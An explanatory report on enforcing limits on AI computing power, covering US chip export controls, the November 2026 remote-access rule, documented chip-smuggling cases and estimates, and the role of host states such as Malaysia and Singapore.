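# Enforcing limits on AI computing power where local actors oppose them

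## What are compute-use controls, and who opposes them?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A compute-use control is a rule about who may hold compute, where they may hold it, how much they may have, or what they may use it for. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra requirements on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would ban the largest training runs.

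Each rule has an enforcer, which is the state, company or international body that tries to ensure compliance. Local actors are the other parties with practical power over the place where the chips are located: the owner, the data-centre operator, the utility, the local authority, sometimes an armed group, and the government of the host state (the state on whose territory the chips are located). Some of them lose money or standing if the rule works, but the enforcer may still need their help.

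### Why regulate chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models over a network in minutes, but chips are physical objects. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the usual three reasons why this helps a regulator. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. The computation a chip performs can also be counted, which gives a rough proxy for the resulting system's capability.

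The chips in question are AI accelerators, built for training and running AI. Nvidia's H100, the reference point in most discussions, has 80 billion transistors. Very few firms can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. An enforcer with influence over a handful of factories can therefore track new chips from the start or, in an extreme case, stop their production.

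That advantage may not last. Ansari warns that the period of concentrated manufacturing is ending, while the chip-level controls that treaties would need are still years from wide use. Those controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and enough of the new chips would take about four more years to spread. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Their analysis also excludes consumer graphics cards, which are very numerous.

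### How the rules count

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 10,000 of them at full speed would reach the threshold in a little under 12 days. Real clusters run well below peak speed, so a month is more realistic.

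Data centres hold a mix of chips, so analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously.

US export law measures computing power in its own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The newest US rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both conversions can be right, since a newer chip can have more than twice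 the TPP of an H100.

Each of these lines is a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a rule applies. It matters whether the threshold is on speed or on total computation. A cluster of 750 H100s is at the American limit on speed, but running at full speed it would pass the European limit on total computation in about five months. Proposals also differ on where to set the threshold. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give a figure for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread.

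### Four points of control

The oldest American controls apply at the point of sale. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller can ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States. Sale rules also depend on the buyer's nationality. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even when it operates outside China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Sale rules require little of anyone at the destination, because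 it is the seller who has to comply, and the seller usually has a business it could lose by breaking them.

Location rules govern where a chip is after it is sold, and most are still proposals. One of the Senate bills described in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would go further by gathering chips into monitored facilities. Location rules depend on either someone reporting where the chip is or the chip itself providing proof.

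A rule can also apply to a data centre's customers. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could legally rent them remotely from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere (known as remote access). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rental supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. A US rule has restricted this practice since 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count together towards that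 threshold.

The controls also cover chips already installed. An operator that later switches to such customers needs permission, and operators that already served them got 90 days to obtain a licence. The enforcer's options are more limited if an operator refuses. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. This is a serious threat to an operator that wants more chips but a weaker one to an operator that has enough, though fines, prosecution and a place on a trade blacklist remain possible.

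The last point of control is the work that the chips run. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold belongs here because it applies to the training run, regardless of who owns the hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². This work is the hardest of the four points to see from outside. Ansari notes that existing thresholds rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Software can recognise AI training from power and network readings, with 95% accuracy in one line of research, but only where the data centre cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

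Governments mix these points in practice. The November rule is about customers, but it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts for users, and that exemption depends on what the chips are used for. This mixing makes enforcement harder, because an exporter can check a buyer's name from an office in California, but finding out what a rented chip computes takes the help of somebody close to the machine.

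### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcer's job by what could go wrong with a chip. New chips could go missing before they reach a monitored site, so the enforcer tracks each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Chips made earlier may be in hidden sites, computing facilities that their owners never declared, so the enforcer has to find those sites. And the operator of a monitored site could still break the rules, which the enforcer has to prevent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job slightly differently, into checking that declared uses are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared uses, which can take place in a well-known data centre as easily as in a secret one.

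Koopmanschap and Barten describe a heavy regime for monitored sites: inspectors with continuous access, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check whether the results match. If doubt remains, the enforcer switches off the hardware and, in the worst case, shuts the whole facility. They judge this technically sufficient, and think the same of tracking new chips, because few factories make them. They expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds drop, because a small computing site looks much like any other commercial building.

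They also say that they assess only technical feasibility, and that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions" may limit enforcement before technical problems do. Where local actors oppose the controls, these frictions probably change the order of the list, and the task that looks safest on paper may be the first to fail when the host withdraws its support. Shutdown works as a last resort only if somebody loyal to the enforcer can reach the switch. Tracking new chips happens mostly at factories whose governments can support the rule, whereas monitoring a site needs continuing local consent.

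An enforcer can apply these controls in two broad ways, through digital enforcement or physical boundaries. Digital enforcement acts through the chip's own hardware and software or through its network connections, such as a location check, a licence that expires or an account that the provider closes. A physical boundary is a place where people and barriers control the movement of the machines or access to them, such as a customs post, a factory gate or a locked server hall.

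### Four cases of opposition

"Local opposition" covers very different situations. Ansari sorts adversaries by resources into commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups and nation-states. Enforcement depends just as much on who has legal authority over the building that houses the computers, and whether they can exercise it there.

In the first case, the host state accepts the rule but chip owners or brokers do not. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (moving them to a place or user that their export terms do not allow), would be an example if the suspicion is right. Such opponents can stay silent about their customers, file false papers, move servers, or hide behind a chain of companies, but they cannot forbid anyone to comply. If they use force or seize someone else's equipment, they face the police. They also cannot make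 chips, so they must keep some supplier willing to sell to them and repair what breaks. The host state can order disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to report their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A government may agree to a rule but lack the inspectors, engineers and register of data centres needed to apply it, or customs officers who can tell a controlled server from an ordinary one. The opponents are the same owners and brokers, who use the same tricks and depend as much on foreign suppliers, but they face less risk. They may not answer an official demand for records. An enforcer can supply some of the missing staff and expertise. Mint reports that the United States is sending export-control officers to its embassies, though these officers have no power to search in the host country and need local officials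 to give them access.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a government is unable to enforce compute controls or is choosing not to. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which could describe either weak policing or deliberate tolerance. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. If it mistakes a shortage of inspectors for tolerance, it may make a willing host government unwilling to cooperate.

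The situation is different when the host state itself refuses. In May 2025 the US government issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's commerce ministry objected that Washington was interfering even with how Chinese companies used Chinese-made chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the same ministry threatened countermeasures after the rule of November 2026. This second dispute is a less clear case of a host state refusing, because the data centres are in third countries and China is objecting as their customers' home country.

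A refusing state has every tool that owners and brokers have, as well as the law. It can forbid companies on its soil to answer an enforcer's questions, turn inspectors away, seize equipment, and defend a site with soldiers. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A state cannot easily replace the supply chain, however, and most states have no AI chip industry. China does make AI chips, and shares in its largest chip manufacturer rose by as much as 9% after the November rule on bets that demand for domestic alternatives would grow, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

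Withholding repairs and software updates is a slower form of pressure. Servers fail, and accelerators rely on software from their maker. An owner cut off from both repairs and updates can strip some machines for parts and stay on old software, so an embargo would shrink capacity gradually, over years.

Opposition can also come from a group that holds territory against its own government. The recognised government may have signed every agreement, and may even invite the enforcer in, but it cannot give the enforcer access to that territory. The group can hide or seize a site, threaten the staff into running it, forbid them to talk to outsiders, and shoot at inspectors. But it would struggle to maintain a large site, because it has no chip industry and cannot buy openly from a manufacturer. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents also needs ten megawatts and large chillers, which would be hard to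 keep running in a war zone without a working grid. A hundred H100-equivalents would be easier to run. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, they fit in a 12-metre container and draw about 100 kilowatts, which diesel generators can supply.

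## How well have chip export controls worked against unwilling buyers and brokers?

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are the largest test so far of a compute-use control that the people subject to it want to break. Most of those people are private actors, either Chinese companies and institutes that want the chips or brokers in the United States and Southeast Asia who earn a premium by supplying them. The United States has almost no power to enforce the restrictions inside China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that selling the restricted chips is legal there. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly limit what American investigators can do on Chinese soil, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a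 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. So the United States has to stop a chip before it gets to China, usually in a third country.

### What has to go right

A sale to China needs a licence. Until November 2026, a seller could ship to a local company in Malaysia or Singapore without one, provided the chips were staying there. The buyer vouches for this in an end-user declaration, which names the company that will own and use the servers. The exporter checks the declaration against blacklists and its other information, and must follow up anything suspicious. After delivery, the exporter or BIS may visit the site to check that the servers are there.

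Nearly every step relies on someone who profits from the sale. Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build its chips into servers, and they sell to end users directly or through layers of distributors. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives everyone along this chain a reason not to check too closely. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, and BIS can fine companies that break them unknowingly but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and enough smuggling could indeed lead Washington to bar it from selling to whole countries.

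Checking the buyer's name is of limited help when the owner is Chinese and the sale is legal anyway. The California server maker Aivres shared the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until it changed its name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in March 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies*. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, more than half of it computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The article cautions that the trade records do not establish any illegal transfer to China.

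Site visits have a different weakness, since they show only where chips are on the day of the visit. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from The Information, a technology news outlet, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian front company. The chips sat in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks, in case Nvidia came to inspect, and then went to China. An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found the chips in place.

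### One guilty plea and two large indictments

The best-established smuggling case is fairly small. On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million in transfers from China. In the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, authorities also charged two other businessmen, who are presumed innocent, and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

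The biggest case is still at the charging stage. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, of Bangkok. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

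The $2.5 billion is the value of everything OBON bought. Prosecutors claim that most of the servers went on to China, but the only figure they give is at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants, one of whom sat on Super Micro's board, filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the company's compliance staff, and prepared some of the replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection.

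Checking how much power OBON's purchases required might have raised suspicion sooner. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run what it bought, in a country that has a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in total. Nvidia rejects this reasoning. Engadget reports that the company sees a start-up's growth plans in a friendly country as an opportunity for America rather than a warning sign.

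In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, about two years before the charges. Prosecutors say that the paperwork named customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that freight companies then forwarded the servers to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). One order, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of the alleged conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, enforcement failed in that case because nobody had a duty to act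 on it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, and no prosecutor has charged the company. The best public evidence that some of its chips went to China is a Bloomberg count quoted by Epoch AI. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove diversion, since some of the chips could have been in storage or awaiting installation.

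Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In a December 2025 statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it on site in the previous six months and found no evidence of violations. Governments have continued to ask questions. As of November 2026, according to an Associated Press report on WOKV, Singapore had confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia was examining whether chips had left the country again.

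The American response was slow. Raj, in *Explained*, dates the US investigation to 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, the trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Equipment may have kept arriving in between. Trade records obtained by the New York Times and cited by Hindustan Times show that a Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

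Sources disagree about how much the listing will change. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, notes that BIS left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and BIS presumes it will refuse requests to supply a listed company. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven companies, calls that company's listing "erroneous", according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

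### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate of the scale of smuggling, 140,000 chips in 2024, is the median of a simulation by Grunewald and Fist. In the main one of the two routes they model, shell companies buy chips in third countries and brokers sell them in China, so the yearly total is the number of brokers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which reuses these inputs, gives ranges of 38 to 150 brokers and 204 to 12,000 chips per broker. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 brokers and 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000 chips, which is close to the published median.

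The other route is through cloud companies acting as fronts. Grunewald and Fist assume between one and ten of these, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40% to 99% of them. They give a 75% chance that only the broker route was major in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes were, and about a 5% chance that their whole framework is wrong.

Because these inputs are so uncertain, the resulting estimate is too. The paper's summary gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and Epoch AI quotes a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, the same researchers had forecast a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They say their focus on how large-scale smuggling could succeed probably understates the difficulties, and that they tried to allow for this in the final model. As a separate check, they searched Chinese online marketplaces and found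 132 listings for restricted chips and servers. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, which runs through the end of 2025, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Adding up alleged diversions outside China and adjusting for undetected ones gives about 530,000, while estimating sales on the Chinese grey market gives about 700,000. The agreement between these figures is only limited reassurance, because both estimates use some of the same cases and the grey-market estimate follows the CNAS method.

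Counts from documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments probably contained several hundred chips. Both figures are minimums, since private companies do not publish their purchases and a mislabelled server would not appear in a search for Nvidia products.

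Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a further $4.6 billion worth of chips as reaching China through companies with opaque ownership. However, that figure is the value of Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases, and Nvidia has catalogued much of the equipment in Southeast Asia. Excluding the $4.6 billion, the documented flow is about $15 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate that several billion dollars' worth of chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, which is hundreds of times more.

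Bloomberg's figure of 115,000 processors, which Engadget relays, differs from the other figures because it describes building plans. Operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house that many restricted Nvidia chips. The plans suggest that developers expected to get the chips somehow, but they are weak evidence that the chips have arrived. US officials now reportedly believe that at least 115,000 have reached China.

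Nvidia disputed the smuggling reports in 2025, telling the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but this became hard to defend after Hao Global pleaded guilty. Nvidia's practical argument is better. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes a company spokesman as saying that data centres are too complex to assemble easily from smuggled parts, and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

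Sellers have found ways around the lack of official support for smuggled chips. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* describes complete racks on sale in China with the software and components to plug straight into a data centre. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, mentions a growing Chinese trade in repairing restricted Nvidia chips. So the lack of official support probably makes a smuggled chip more expensive to run and shortens its life. Nvidia says that Chinese buyers no longer need its hardware because Huawei's has improved, but the Financial Times found them paying about 50% more than the American price for it in mid-2025.

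### Why court cases cannot settle the number

The leakage rate, or the share of controlled chips that ends up with forbidden users, is hard to estimate because prosecutions cover only the schemes that somebody noticed, and nobody knows what fraction of the total those are. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80% for that fraction, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its table of alleged diversions adds up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those reached China, the true total would be between 350,000 (if they made up 80% of the smuggling) and 2.8 million (if they made up 10%).

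The alleged total of 280,000 chips is shaky because about 250,000 of them come from the Super Micro case, which no court has decided, and Megaspeed, over which no one has been charged. Epoch ties only Hao Global's entry to a plea deal. That entry covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, or about 0.6% of the total.

Charges also tend to give dollar values, which can include attempted exports. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order would normally hold eight chips each, so the order works out at about $35,000 a chip. At that price, Hao Global's 1,776 chips were worth some $60 million, well under half of the $160 million in the Justice Department's statement. Fines are no better as a measure. Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026, but $252 million of that was a single penalty over chip-making equipment.

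A run of new indictments, like the one in 2025 and 2026, might mean more smuggling, more investigators, or just that some long investigations had ended. Court files also don't show how many chips buyers gave up trying to get, though stopping those purchases is the point of the policy.

### What Malaysia and Singapore added

A host state can apply its own law to people and warehouses that American agents cannot reach. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. A broker who forwards servers containing these chips from Kuala Lumpur to China without a permit now risks action by Malaysian customs as well as American prosecutors. But the rule affects only people who apply for permits or whom an inspector happens to stop. In November 2026 the Malaysian government was still trying to establish whether Megaspeed's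 chips had left the country, though some could have left before the rule took effect.

Malaysia's new duty on data centres to report chip imports and power use could help more, because it makes it possible to do the OBON arithmetic routinely. A site that has imported 10,000 H100-equivalents should draw about ten megawatts when running, so a draw of only two would be a reason to question the operator. Malaysia can also give its data centres orders that no American agency could give directly. NextShark reports that the country said it would tell them not to host or serve any of the seven blacklisted companies.

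In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of servers worth $390 million. A fraud charge did not require Singapore to adopt the American export ban into its own law, which makes it politically much easier for a country that trades with both sides. But the servers had already gone on to Malaysia, so Singapore could prosecute the alleged false statement more easily than it could find them.

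Nobody has measured how much smuggling these steps prevented. Epoch AI estimates smuggled compute at about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, three times its estimate for 2024, but tighter American rules in the spring of 2025 had also given buyers more reason to smuggle. The American licence requirements of November 2026 covered both countries despite their cooperation.

### The enforcer's own capacity

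Even with willing hosts, checks require staff. Grunewald and Fist report that in mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, handling investigations, inspections and contacts with companies. The agency reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Its enforcement budget that year was $55 million, less than half of the $140 million that Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers earned from three reported cases. Washington has begun sending more officers to embassies, which should help, but a few more people still cannot keep track of tens of thousands of servers.

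One response is to have the chips report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software might allow. Another is to reduce the number of people BIS has to trust. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the government certify distributors and allow only preapproved logistics companies to carry the chips, with digital waybills and a duty to report to BIS. These rules would have made the Earthmade scheme, as prosecutors describe it, harder to carry out, but they would have done less against Super Micro, a large manufacturer that would surely have qualified for any certificate.

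### Did the controls fail?

Chip export controls have caused failed tenders and supplier shortages for the Chinese military but have not cut off its access, according to WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm. The firm searched Chinese military procurement records and found the A100, which the United States banned from export to China in October 2022, in 177 of them. Many of the records concern small orders for a single server with eight processors, and not every attempted purchase succeeded.

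The evidence is mixed for large buyers. The main evidence of failure is the scale of smuggling. If Epoch's median estimate is right, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI owned at the end of 2025. The Financial Times traced at least $1 billion worth of chips to Chinese sellers in three months of that year, and one distributor compared the supply to a seafood market. According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

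Chinese companies spent heavily on inferior chips that they could buy legally, which is the best evidence that the controls raised costs. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules. Between its introduction in 2024 and its ban in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI equates to the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is roughly $80,000 per H100 equivalent, more than twice the price in the Earthmade order. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the H20 is better at running finished models than its raw speed suggests. Still, companies with that much money would hardly have bought so many H20s if smugglers could have reliably supplied H100s at a 50% premium. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

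The controls have therefore worked more like a steep, uneven tax than a ban. That may be enough for a government that wants to slow a rival down, because it still limits how much computing power the rival can afford, but not for the stricter treaties, which must prevent every large training run. Running at full speed in one cluster, Hao Global's 1,776 chips would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about a week.

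## Can one state's compute rules be enforced inside another state that rejects them?

Chip controls could be avoided by renting chips in a third country as well as by smuggling, and until November 2026 renting apparently broke no American rule. In October 2023 BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, the wording did not settle whether a chip that stays in Malaysia and computes for a customer in Shenzhen is "for" that customer. Data-centre builders read the rule as allowing this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above where their economies would suggest.

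BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap. Enforcing it will be harder than enforcing a ban on sales, because a seller usually has offices and bank accounts within reach of an American court. A limit on rentals has to change how a Malaysian company in Malaysia serves a customer whose government rejects the limit. If the servers are in China, American officials need the Chinese government's permission even to inspect them.

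### What the November rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on publication on 19 November, while BIS still collects comments on it. Its main control, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for serving companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of such customers, but in export law that includes being aware of a high probability that it has them, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask.

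National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, which allows a more exact conversion than the rounded figure of 750 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold, which in practice means the 95th eight-chip server. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 of them are enough. They come in racks of 72, and a data centre crosses the threshold with its fourth rack. The threshold is fixed while chips get faster, so with each generation an operator can rent out fewer machines before it needs permission.

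This threshold is low by industry standards. At the price in the Earthmade order, 758 H100s would cost about $27 million. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, they would draw around three-quarters of a megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. It was never enforced, and the November rule formally abolishes it. For a treaty that bans large training runs, though, 758 chips is a lot. At full speed, they would take a little over two weeks to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

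Data centres count together only if they share work as a single system, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the threshold at each one. Chips scattered like this would be poorly suited to a single training run, which needs a constant exchange of data, but would work well enough for answering users' questions with a finished model. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but an operator trying to stay below the threshold on paper would start the same way.

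The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company barred from renting in Johor could still rent in Virginia, as far as this rule goes. This is the least worrying gap for enforcement, because American officials can get a court order for the records and, if necessary, search the building.

### Finding out who the customer is

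The November rule extends the ownership test for chip sales to rentals. BIS had restated that test on 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes. The exporter must now obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

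According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the licence requirement also covers computing for a customer with no base in China if that customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese end user. So a server maker in California may have to find out, through a data centre in Malaysia, what an AI company in Singapore does for its clients. The server maker has no contract with the AI company and no right to inspect its records. If the AI company lies, the data centre may unknowingly pass the lie on to the server maker.

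BIS deals with missing information better than with false information. Missing customer information is a red flag for the exporter even when the data centre is unable to provide it, so an honest operator may lose its supply because it keeps poor records. A dishonest operator can keep its supply if its records look complete.

BIS also reads the older rule of October 2023 strictly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, in BIS's view, the rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS takes to mean using more than half of its total compute. BIS adds that companies in breach should report themselves.

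A site can pass one test and fail the other. A data centre that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies passes the older test, because 40% is below one half, but exceeds the new threshold of 8,000,000 TPP more than five times over. A small site that rents all of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company is under the new threshold but fails the older test. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that followed this instruction would pass the older test but could still fail the new one.

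### Duties that begin after installation

The rule applies to chips that are already installed because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an "in-country transfer", the export-law term for a change of use or user within the same foreign country. The operator needs a licence for such a transfer even though the chips have not moved.

WilmerHale stresses that the rule binds anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American-owned operators abroad get no exception. The usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts does not apply if anyone in the chain knows of the prohibited use. According to National Law Review, exporters have to warn each recipient that a later change of use will need permission. An operator that has received this warning will find it hard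 to claim ignorance.

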